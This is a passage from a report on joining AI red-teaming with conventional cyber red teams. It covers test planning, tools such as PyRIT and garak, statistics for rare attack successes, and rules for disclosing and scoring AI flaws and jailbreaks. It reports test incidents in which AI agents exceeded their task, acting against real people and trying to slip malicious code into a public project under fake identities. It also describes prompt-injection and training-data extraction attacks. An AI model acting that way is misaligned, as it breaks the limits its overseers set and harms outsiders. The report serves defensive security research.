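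AI complicates permission because the assistant may run on another company's model. The host may be unable to give permission on that supplier's behalf, and Sinha and colleagues point out that the usage policies of leading AI suppliers often don't protect good-faith security research. The team therefore needs the supplier's agreement too, or it could lose its accounts during the exercise. The rules also have to cover which kinds of harmful content testers may try to produce and how they must handle it afterwards. OWASP's list includes content restrictions and data handling, along with a way to restore the system to its earlier state.

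A team that uses AI agents as testers needs even stricter rules. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge when it noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that agents had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to win over its maintainer. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

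Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. A professional tester would probably have understood that "solve this challenge" did not include tricking a stranger, but the rules can't rely on an agent understanding that. AISI concluded that evaluators should justify internet access each time, watch tests as they run, block actions outside the scope and design tests assuming that a capable model may exceed its instructions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this newer model attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, in tests where another AI simulated the whole environment.

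### The people

OWASP wants a team that knows adversarial machine learning, prompting, penetration testing, social science and ethics, risk assessment, clear writing, and how companies build and deploy generative AI. Few people have more than two or three of these skills. Pairing an AI tester with a network tester on each goal would probably work better than assigning one group to the model and another to the network, because both testers would follow the contract theft from the first email to the exfiltration. Dividing the work by skill would recreate the separate teams the host was trying to join.

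The host can also protect testers from some of the distressing material. During planning, it can leave out upsetting tests that have little to do with the product. For the rest, software can blur images and sort the results so that a person reviews only the doubtful cases. Testing an email assistant is fairly mild work, but somebody may still have to write convincing threats to see how the assistant summarises them.

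### Reconnaissance and a model that changes

In reconnaissance, a cyber team maps the computers and services it can reach and finds out who works where. A joint team also finds out what the model reads, which tools it can use, which languages and file types it accepts, and where its output goes. Learning that the assistant's search account can open every folder matters more than learning the details of the model's architecture. OWASP's guide suggests investigating that architecture, down to the number of layers, which could help with an attack on the model's mathematics.

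OWASP says testers of products built deep into a business may learn more if they start with some inside information, or from an "assumed breach", in which the host gives them the position an attacker would have after an early success. Here, the host could put a hostile message straight into the mailbox. The team would not test the mail filter, but it would have more time to see what the assistant does next.

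The model may also change while the team is working. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) had completed it in 6 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulation that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for the Cooling Tower result.

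If the supplier changes an assistant's model partway through an exercise, the team might combine results from two different models. Network testers have the same problem when someone patches a server, but the administrator can usually say what the patch changed. The best solution is for the supplier to keep one version available throughout. Otherwise, the team can record the version and settings with every attempt and repeat a small, fixed set of attacks each morning. If those results change sharply, the team has reason to stop and ask the supplier what happened.

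### OWASP's four phases

OWASP's guide divides the testing into four phases:

| Phase | What OWASP includes | What the team might test on the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Bias, harmful output, resistance to attack, origin of the model and its training data | Whether the model obeys instructions in a document |
| Implementation | System prompt, filters, data that the product retrieves | Whether a hostile message gets past the injection filter |
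| System | Servers, suppliers' components, links between the model and other software | Whether the search account can open the legal folder |
| Runtime | Users, agents, business processes, monitoring | Whether an employee approves a false payment, and whether anyone notices |

These phases are organized by product layer, while the stages of a cyber exercise track the attacker's progress from first access to stolen data. OWASP argues that starting with the model lets a team catch many problems early. This suits a developer still building the product better than a company that has bought an assistant and has six weeks to test it. The AI testers could spend three weeks measuring how often the model follows strangers' instructions before anyone checked the search account's permissions.

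One of OWASP's own examples supports starting elsewhere. According to OWASP, the attacks on Microsoft's Copilot that researchers showed at the 2024 Black Hat security conference relied mostly on weak search permissions rather than flaws in the model. A joint team could use the four phases as a checklist but order them according to the goals. For the theft of the contracts, it would look at the sending tool and the search account on the first day.

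OWASP has since published a manual with eight phases. According to the AI security vendor NeuralTrust, the manual covers an entire engagement, starting with planning and scoping, when the team sets its objectives and finds people with the right skills. This structure is closer to how cyber red teams already organise their work.

### PyRIT, garak and Metasploit

PyRIT and garak are free tools that automate attacks on generative AI. Microsoft's PyRIT is a kit for building attacks. A tester gives it an objective and a target, and it can rewrite messages in many ways, such as translating them or putting them in images. It can also use a second language model to converse with the target and change approach after each refusal. A scorer, which may also be a language model, judges whether each reply met the objective.

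Nvidia's garak works more like a scanner. Each of its many probes sends one type of attack, and detectors check the replies for signs that the attack worked. Garak sends each prompt several times and reports how often the attacks failed. A team might run it overnight to find a weak area, then use PyRIT to attack that area more persistently.

Metasploit, a widely used tool for conventional penetration testing, mostly contains attacks on known flaws in particular software. The tester picks one that suits the target and chooses what to run if it succeeds. A successful attack often gives the tester control of a program or computer, which they can use to attack the next one. A success in garak means only that a detector flagged some text, so the tester still has to find out whether that text could cause any damage.

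In 2025, Sinha and colleagues complained that AI red-teaming tools were largely unmaintained research code, focused on the model and poorly integrated with the tools cyber teams use. PyRIT and garak are better maintained, and both can attack a complete product through its ordinary web address. A tester can capture a request to the assistant with a conventional web-testing tool and have PyRIT resend it with different attacks inserted. PyRIT also includes some attacks adapted from garak. On the cybersecurity side, Kali Linux, the standard collection of security tools, now includes software that lets an AI agent operate the other tools.

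A joint exercise most needs to connect AI findings with conventional security findings, but testers still do this mostly by hand. If a garak scan shows that the assistant obeys a hidden instruction, and testers use Metasploit to get into a server the assistant can reach, a person generally has to notice that the two results belong together.

### No successes in 300 attempts

A model's responses to the same prompt vary, so the team has to estimate how often an attack works. OWASP's guide recommends repeating each prompt and gives the example of flagging one that succeeds after 15 attempts. Flagging such a prompt is sensible, but 15 failures would be weak evidence that an attack doesn't work.

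Suppose the true chance of success per attempt is *p*, and attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, the team sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If all 300 attempts fail, the upper limit on the true success rate is 0.99 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A team would still see 300 failures in a row about 5 per cent of the time if the true rate were 1 per cent, so it can't rule out rates below about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives an approximate limit. After 15 failures, the limit is still about 18 per cent, and getting it down to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 attempts.

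If each attack message has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who sends 200 independent messages has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. At that success rate, a company could block every attack in a 300-attempt test and still lose its contracts within a week.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the team wrote ten messages and sent each 30 times, it made 300 attempts but tried only ten ideas. In the extreme case, where each message either always works or never does, the 300 attempts provide only as much evidence as ten, and the limit rises to 26 per cent. Runs can also affect each other. In AISI's July incident, one agent left accounts and files on the public internet that agents in other runs found and used.

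Even 300 well-chosen, independent attempts only put an upper limit on the success rate of the kinds of attack the team tried. If one wording in 10,000 always works, a team that tries 300 wordings at random will miss it 97 per cent of the time, and its report will still be statistically correct. An attacker who keeps adjusting his messages might find that wording and could then succeed every time. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks in this way to break defences that standard attacks had almost never beaten. The 1 per cent limit is useful for accidental errors, such as the assistant picking the wrong recipient, because no one is searching for the inputs that cause them.

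### From separate findings to an attack path

By this stage the team might know that the model sometimes follows instructions from outsiders, that the search account can open every folder and that the sending tool accepts any address. Cyber red teams are used to chaining such findings into one attack. With an AI model in the chain, a team may instead multiply the rates for each step, which can understate the risk. A 2 per cent injection rate and a filter that misses half of all attacks would give 1 per cent, but the true rate is higher if the messages that fool the model are also the ones the filter is most likely to miss.

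A safer method is to run the whole attack on a copy of the system, using invented contracts that each contain a unique phrase. If one of these phrases appears in a mailbox outside the company, the attack path works. The team can then count complete thefts, which matter more to the host than successful injections.

The host also wants to know whether anyone noticed the attack. In a cyber exercise, the defenders often don't know that a test is under way, though one or two managers do and can stop it. The team records when each step happened, then compares those times with when the first alarm went off and when somebody acted on it. The defenders can greatly change the outcome. *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, 2026) describes two red-team engagements by the US cybersecurity agency that ended very differently.

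AI adds a new kind of evidence for defenders to look for. OWASP recommends keeping tamper-proof logs of prompts at every stage, including after the product has added retrieved documents or rewritten the text. It also recommends watching for small oddities that add up, even if each is too minor to set off an alarm. A joint team can test this by sending its 200 messages slowly over a month, as a patient thief might. If no alarm goes off, the team should ask the defenders to work out from the logs how the contracts got out. A company that can't do this in an exercise, when the attackers are available to help, is unlikely to manage it after a real theft.

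### Reporting and retesting

In the arrangement Sinha and colleagues describe, the red team must demonstrate each weakness and argue fairly for how serious it is, and the host works with the team on the fix. If a failure occurs on only some attempts, the report should also give the model version, the number of attempts and successes, the variety of attacks and what the testers knew.

OWASP suggests tracking the rate at which a team discovers vulnerabilities, the time to detection, coverage, false alarms and how well fixes work. The discovery rate is the easiest to improve without making anything safer, because the team can report twenty rewordings of one attack as twenty findings. OWASP says the real measure of success is whether the exercise tested the use cases and attacks it set out to test.

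Retesting is simple if the fix is a permission change, because testers can read the new rule, try to get around it, and check a month later that nobody has restored the old setting.

Showing that a fix worked is much harder if the fix is more training or a better filter. Suppose an attack worked in 3 of 300 attempts before the fix and none of 300 afterwards. This is weak evidence of improvement, because if the fix had done nothing and three successes had fallen at random among the 600 attempts, all three would have come before the fix about one time in eight. The second result is also consistent with a success rate of up to 1 per cent, which is about the rate measured before the fix. To show that a rare failure has become rarer, the team needs thousands of attempts, including new attacks as well as the old ones, in case the fix only taught the model to recognise the messages in the first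 report.

### AI models that attack networks

Thousands of attempts are practical only with automation, which PyRIT and garak provide for the AI half of the exercise. The conventional half also became much easier to automate in 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that these OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

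*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. The network has separate sections for office work, management and research, and nobody planted a way in for the models to find. Each model began on a computer that could reach the network but had no login to it. The model was told to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator in the research section and received no other guidance. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

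GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. (The five hours presumably refers to its fastest run.) The formula for 300 failures also works in reverse, and 12 successes out of 12 imply a true success rate of at least about 78 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, if the runs were independent. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but the figure applies only to this network and these conditions, some of which helped the models:

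- AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions might refuse the same task.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems responding to alarms.
- A set of Windows protections, including one for login credentials, was off for technical reasons.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as computers inside the network and skip an early stage of the attack.

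Real networks are full of wrong settings, and finding them is part of an attacker's job, so the router mistake limits the result less than the lack of defenders does. Staff watching a company's network might have caught a model during those 15 hours, and the test can't show how often. Zero Energy also contains no AI product to attack, so it doesn't measure how well these models would find a path through an email assistant.

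Models also still fail at some conventional hacking. The security company Irregular tests them on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 per cent of the challenges in the "Hard" category, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the "Elite" category above it.

The price is probably the most important number for a red team. If a thorough attack on an internal network costs a few hundred dollars in computing, a company can repeat it after every major change instead of once a year. It would still have to pay for a safe copy of the network and for people to supervise, and it may need the supplier's help to get a model that will carry out the attack. The team also has to change its attacker profile, because a small criminal group may soon have skills that the team used to attribute only to governments. Constantin reports that the UK's National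 Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to reassess their resilience.

Human testers would then spend less time on routine intrusion and more on choosing goals, keeping agents within scope and judging results. They would also have more time for harms that a model can't easily score, such as a cruel reply to a grieving customer.

### SABER and other joint exercises

The most ambitious public plan for a joint team is Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It aims to build an AI red team that can test military systems in realistic conditions and serve as a model for others. DARPA says that most known attacks on AI, such as poisoned data or physical patches that fool a camera, have been shown only in simulations or well-controlled settings. So nobody knows how much they would matter on a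 battlefield. The programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said the unexplored question is how an adversary could "combine these things to cause real harm".

The targets include a self-driving ground vehicle with cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. An attack that blinds one sensor may achieve little if the vehicle can rely on another, so the team has to consider several at once. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that a group that knows only offensive cyber techniques can compete, because the agency will combine the groups it selects into one red team. DARPA also plans to give the team different amounts of information about the target, to see how much difference inside knowledge makes.

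Some companies already run joint exercises. OWASP's guide describes an unnamed organisation whose AI red team works alongside its conventional security teams and uses intelligence about real threats to design multi-stage attacks. The guide gives no results, so it doesn't show whether the two groups found more by working together than they would have separately.

Sinha and colleagues have no data comparing joint teams with separate ones either. SABER's combined team could show what such a team finds, but not what its members would have found working separately. A fair comparison would need several teams of each kind, because with only one of each, the result could depend more on who was in the teams than on how they were organised.

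## Whether existing disclosure rules and security standards can absorb AI

When a joint team finds that an email assistant can leak contracts, the company can change the assistant's permissions, but it can't repair the model, which usually belongs to a supplier. Other companies' products may also use the same model or one with the same weakness. The team therefore has to decide whom to tell and when to publish. Computer security settled most of these questions decades ago, but those answers depend on the flaw being in a particular piece of software that somebody can fix.

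### How security specialists report, number and score flaws

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the people who can fix it, and waits before publishing, often for about 90 days. Without a deadline, a company could ignore the report indefinitely. If the flaw affects several companies, the finder can go to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) has run since 1988. CERT/CC contacts the companies, agrees a date with them and publishes an advisory. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that disclosure made software companies release patches much sooner.

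Security specialists use three systems to make sure they are talking about the same thing:

- CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each individual flaw a number. Many software companies can assign numbers to flaws in their own products.
- CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists classes of flaw, such as SQL injection. It has had an entry for prompt injection since 2024.
- CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates severity from 0 to 10. The scorer considers, for example, whether the attacker needs an account, whether the victim has to do anything, and how badly an attack would damage confidentiality, integrity and availability.

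These systems worked well for EchoLeak, the flaw that let a stranger's email extract files through Microsoft 365 Copilot. Aim Security reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it before anyone published the details. The flaw has a CVE number and a CVSS score of 9.3. Although it was in an AI product, one company owned that product and could change it for every customer at once.

### Where AI flaws fit badly

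The CVE Program's AI working group has drafted a playbook on when an AI flaw should get a CVE number. According to CVE Board minutes, the group thinks most problems arise in the applications that use models rather than in the models themselves. Application flaws fit the CVE system well, because an application has a maker and usually a version number.

Weaknesses in the models are harder to classify. Longpre and colleagues count only two CVEs related to machine learning, which can be right only if their definition excludes EchoLeak. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) uses broader categories, separating flaws in the AI supply chain from attacks on the AI itself. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) finds that AI still has no widely accepted counterpart to CVE, CWE or CVSS.

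One difficulty is that many models can share a weakness. When a software flaw affects many products, it is usually because they share code, which engineers can search for. But two language models from rival companies may have no code in common and still be vulnerable to the same jailbreak. Nobody can list the affected products without trying the attack on each, and the person who found it may not have permission to do that. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, describes jailbreaks that work across a wide range of requests as coordination problems that no vendor can handle alone.

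AI flaws can also be hard to reproduce. A developer who receives a bug report normally tries to reproduce the bug. Suppose a prompt succeeds 2 per cent of the time and the developer tries it 20 times. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent, so a conscientious developer would probably conclude that the report was wrong. The developer would need about 149 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. The supplier may also have changed the model since the tester wrote the report, often without a visible change of version.

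CVSS has no metric for how often an attack works. A scorer can mark an attack as complex if it depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, but this is a rough category. An injection that succeeds once in a hundred attempts could get the same score as one that succeeds once in two.

Some developers publish a model's weights (the parameters it learned in training) so that anyone can download and run it. If someone later finds a weakness, the developer can release a better version but can't recall the copies. This is partly a familiar problem, since owners of old routers also fail to install patches. But people train downloaded models further, and their modified copies may keep the weakness under new names. Keeping a weakness private for a set period before disclosing it is less useful when the developer can't repair most of the copies in that time.

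The last difficulty is the definition of a vulnerability. The CVE Program counts a flaw as a vulnerability only if it can damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, which excludes much of the harm that a chatbot can do to its users. The newest version of CVSS accounts for physical injury, such as harm from a hacked insulin pump, but not for racist stereotypes or bad advice.

### A patched flaw that came back

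In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues found that a simple, repetitive request could make ChatGPT depart from its usual behaviour and output text from its training data, some of it personal. They told OpenAI in late August and published at the end of November, after a standard 90-day wait. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had mitigated the problem before publication.

OpenAI stopped the attack without fixing the underlying vulnerability, much as a company might block one malicious file but leave the faulty program in place. According to Security Affairs' *Researchers devised an attack technique to extract ChatGPT training data*, the researchers said that the company had trained its model to refuse such requests or had filtered them out. They considered the vulnerability to be the model's memorisation of a significant amount of its training data.

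Two Dropbox engineers, Breitenbach and Wood (2024), soon found a way round the patch. *Bye Bye Bye* describes their variant of the attack, which worked on OpenAI's models. They reported it in January 2024, and OpenAI confirmed and patched it. They also warned that such attacks transferred to other suppliers' models and to openly released ones. Sinha and colleagues noted that Google later released models with the original weakness.

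The disclosure rules gave OpenAI a reason to fix its own product but made nobody responsible for telling Google. A coordinator might have told Google, but the warning would have helped only if Google had treated memorisation as the problem and tested for variants. If Google had only blocked the same request, the Dropbox variant would probably have worked on its models too.

The case also suggests that a single CVE entry would not be enough for such a flaw. An entry for the original attack would have looked closed once OpenAI patched it. Sinha and colleagues recommend recording the class of flaw and each attack separately, which would keep the underlying weakness on record as open. CWE already lists classes of weakness and CVE lists specific vulnerabilities, so this part of the AI problem requires using the existing system more and inventing less than people sometimes suppose.

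### What Longpre and colleagues would borrow and what they would build

Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, has led a series of proposals on how outsiders should test AI and report what they find. The earliest, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), concerns legal protection. It argues that leading AI companies' terms of service forbid tests that independent researchers need to run. To find out whether a model will produce hate speech, for example, a researcher has to ask for hate speech, which breaks the rules. The company can then close the account or sue.

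One proposal is for AI companies to offer researchers two safe harbours. Under a *legal* safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. Under a *technical* safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend their accounts for the same work. Companies can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal by their prompts, so universities or non-profits could vouch for researchers, or researchers could appeal against a suspension and get reasons.

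The legal half of the proposal is largely borrowed from security research. Security researchers faced threats and lawsuits for years, and in 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge those acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues extend the department's definition of good faith well beyond security flaws, to any behaviour that a company's usage policy normally forbids. A company's promise of legal protection also binds only that company, so a tester whose experiment produces illegal material could still be prosecuted.

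The technical half is newer, because a security researcher can often buy a product and take it apart at home, while someone studying a closed AI model can work only as long as the company keeps their account open. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for AI safety research, partly because the obstacles came from companies' control of their platforms and not from copyright law. The decision was a setback for researchers, but that reasoning supports the argument that they need protection against losing their accounts.

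There is little evidence of how much research the present rules prevent. Longpre and colleagues report at least one case in which a company suspended accounts without warning, but their wider list of problems comes from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues. One problem on that list is that researchers choose milder subjects to avoid trouble. This is plausible but hard to measure, because nobody records the studies that researchers decide not to do.

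AI models' skill at hacking now gives companies a further reason to restrict testers. When Anthropic described the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model in the summer of 2026, it listed penetration testing, red-teaming and bug bounties among the activities it expected to block until it could better control who had access. These activities are a cyber red team's normal work. A company may therefore need outsiders to attack its model while preventing the model from helping them attack anything else.

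In 2025, Longpre and a larger group called for three changes to reporting in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed standard reports and rules of engagement, disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and protect the people who report them, and shared infrastructure to send each report to everyone it concerns. The 2026 paper describes that infrastructure, FLARE-AI, the open-source reporting platform that SEI experts helped to develop.

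Longpre, Zhu and colleagues first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems let people report anonymously. Some accepted only vulnerabilities and others only incidents. Most asked for a model's name but not its version or how the reporter had reached it, details a developer needs to reproduce the flaw. They also found little evidence that AI companies shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same problem.

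The FLARE-AI reporting form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine what the form asks next. If the third answer is yes, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because sending the evidence could be a crime. Otherwise the reporter fills in at least six fields and can download the report or send it simultaneously to several developers, databases and coordinators, including CERT/CC.

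| Part of the proposals | Borrowed from software security | New or much changed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | A breach of an explicit or implicit policy | Policies on safety and other undesirable effects, with or without an attacker |
| Who hears about it | A coordinator who contacts several companies | Automatic routing to AI developers and databases of AI incidents |
| Protection for the finder | Immunity for good-faith research | The same for safety research, and protection of accounts |
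| Evidence | Steps that reproduce the flaw | Model version, access route, and special handling of illegal output |

Most of the procedures come from security, and most of the new work is in deciding what they should cover. This partly supports Sinha and colleagues, who want to extend cybersecurity institutions to AI. It also supports critics of a security-only approach, because people can use the same form to report a data leak or a chatbot that treats some ethnic groups worse.

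FLARE-AI has not yet been shown to lead to more reports or faster repairs. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and watched security researchers use early versions to report real flaws, so the form is probably usable. But when a report goes to several companies, none of them is obliged to read it. Making reports easy to distribute could even make things worse if developers start receiving hundreds of weak reports about other companies' products.

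### Which companies accept reports

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36 per cent had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned risks related to AI. A company may therefore accept reports about its website without saying whether it accepts reports about its model.

Of the largest developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026). Both paid for reports of jailbreaks that could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Researchers had to be accepted into these programmes first and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they could not publish without consent even after a fix. Google DeepMind, Meta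 and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes. Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that had produced guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for problems such as jailbreaks because they take long, cross-disciplinary work to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Each could be right about some jailbreaks. A developer needs to receive a report before it can tell whether the jailbreak can be blocked quickly, so Google's point is a better argument against promising a quick fix than against accepting reports.

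Secrecy is harder to judge. A working method for extracting weapons advice from a model is more dangerous than most software flaws, and publishing it after 90 days could be reckless if the developer has only a partial fix. But a secrecy agreement with no end date hides how long the developer took to fix the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose what seems a sensible compromise. They would keep the prompts and harmful output secret, let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline, and let them warn governments and other developers immediately. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he knows the present arrangements well and would benefit from better ones.

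Anthropic has already moved in this direction for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Its newer programme for Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it at an agreed time and share it with other vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to pressure from the US government. They also want an independent clearing house, modelled on CERT/CC, that would grade reports and inform every affected developer. Some of the largest developers have already agreed to share such information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but outsiders can't see how much they use the agreement.

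Britain has tried adapting vulnerability disclosure to AI. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with the National Cyber Security Centre, considers how far it can help with attacks on AI safeguards. Professional Security reports that the two bodies started from the centre's existing disclosure toolkit and developed principles for bounty and disclosure programmes aimed at safeguard bypasses.

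### Scoring a jailbreak

A dispute in June 2026 showed why severity ratings matter, because Anthropic and the US government had no common scale for judging a jailbreak. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 when researchers at Amazon and other companies reportedly jailbroke it and obtained information useful for cyberattacks. The US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that Anthropic called the finding a potential narrow jailbreak supported only by "verbal evidence", while the government stressed the credibility of whoever reported it.

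When Anthropic restored the model, it published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes it as explicitly modelled on CVSS. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the results:

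- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different offensive tasks does it work on?
- How little skill and effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique?

If the answer to the first question is "not at all", the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other answers. Assessors can raise the final level, for instance when nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, but they cannot lower it.

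Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model discover Log4Shell in December 2021, before any tool could find it, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0, because every scanner can find the flaw. This distinction addresses Sinha and colleagues' complaint about jailbreaks that extract information anyone could find with a web search.

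The fourth question is more awkward because a technique scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and gets full marks once it is public. The level could rise when a researcher publishes, even though the model hasn't changed. That makes sense for measuring current danger, but a developer deciding what to fix first would see the lowest scores on the jailbreaks it heard about privately, while it still had time to act. CVSS avoids this by keeping a base score for the flaw separate from the adjustment for whether attackers have a working method.

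CNAS proposes four slightly different questions. Three resemble parts of CJS: how universal a jailbreak is, how dangerous the material it unlocks is, and how widely people could obtain it. The fourth is whether the jailbreak works only for a single reply or also through a long conversation or an agent's extended task. This is useful to add because a hacker needs many steps to go well. CNAS would also have US government bodies do the assessment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that developers now grade their own failures and have an incentive to understate their severity.

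Neither scale is meant for the theft of contracts through an email assistant, where the victim is the assistant's own user and the attacker learns nothing about hacking. Both also omit most harm that occurs without an attacker. CVSS handles the contract theft better, although it doesn't include a success rate. A joint red team would probably have to report a CVSS score for some findings, a jailbreak level for others, and a plain description of who is harmed for the rest.

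### Anthropic's ledger and the queue for repairs

Even a perfect report is of little use if nobody has time to act on it. The best evidence on this comes from ordinary software flaws that AI models have found. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to its Mythos model so that they can search important software for flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and keeps a public ledger of the results. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for November 2:

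| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reports sent to maintainers, some without that review | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers answered | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Maintainers of open-source projects, who are often volunteers, had patched about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. Some reports were only weeks old, so the eventual share should be higher. But a patch protects only the people who install it.

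The security company VulnCheck judges the record much more harshly. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes in the ledger, only 15 more than in September, and compares them with all 37,966 candidates. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) checks this criticism against Anthropic's figures and concludes that only part of it holds. Comparing fixes with candidates is unfair, because maintainers can't fix flaws nobody has reported to them. Anthropic's figure of 629 also covers every reported flaw it knows has been patched, whereas VulnCheck counted entries marked as fixed in the ledger. Any flaws that partners such as Microsoft found and repaired in their own products don't appear.

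VulnCheck's criticism of quality is better supported. Anthropic says 94.2 per cent of the reviewed findings were real, but that figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers will probably never fix. In October Anthropic began offering projects an opt-in scanning service. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 34 reports from it. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to judge nine, so about a quarter of the judged reports described a vulnerability. This is one project, and a security firm may count a bug as real that a maintainer doesn't regard as a security problem. Still, maintainers do the repairs, so their judgement determines how much of their time a report wastes.

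Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that human checking is the bottleneck. The CVE numbering system is under the same pressure. In the spring, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported a forecast of 70,135 new CVEs for the year, compared with 48,171 in 2025. By November 9, VulnCheck had counted 93,450. Participants in the CVE Program's July forum on AI (2026) said the extra reports were adding work at every stage, from checking to repair, but that more vulnerabilities don't necessarily mean more risk.

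These figures concern flaws that AI found and don't directly measure flaws in AI. But some of the same people handle both kinds of report. If maintainers are struggling with bugs that have a known fix, a report that a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of attempts may wait a long time. The joint team can improve its chances of a prompt response by reporting the number of attempts and the whole path to the damage, and by naming the one permission or line of code that would block that path.

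### Where official frameworks place AI

Governments and standards bodies have mostly tried to fit AI into something they already had. They disagree about what that should be.

CISA argued in 2024 that AI red-teaming belongs within AI testing, and AI testing within software testing. It gave three reasons. Software has always been able to hurt people, as when faults in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine killed several patients in the 1980s. Engineers already test software for reliability in unexpected conditions, as they do with automatic brakes. Ordinary software can also be unpredictable, because some bugs appear only when operations happen to run in a particular order.

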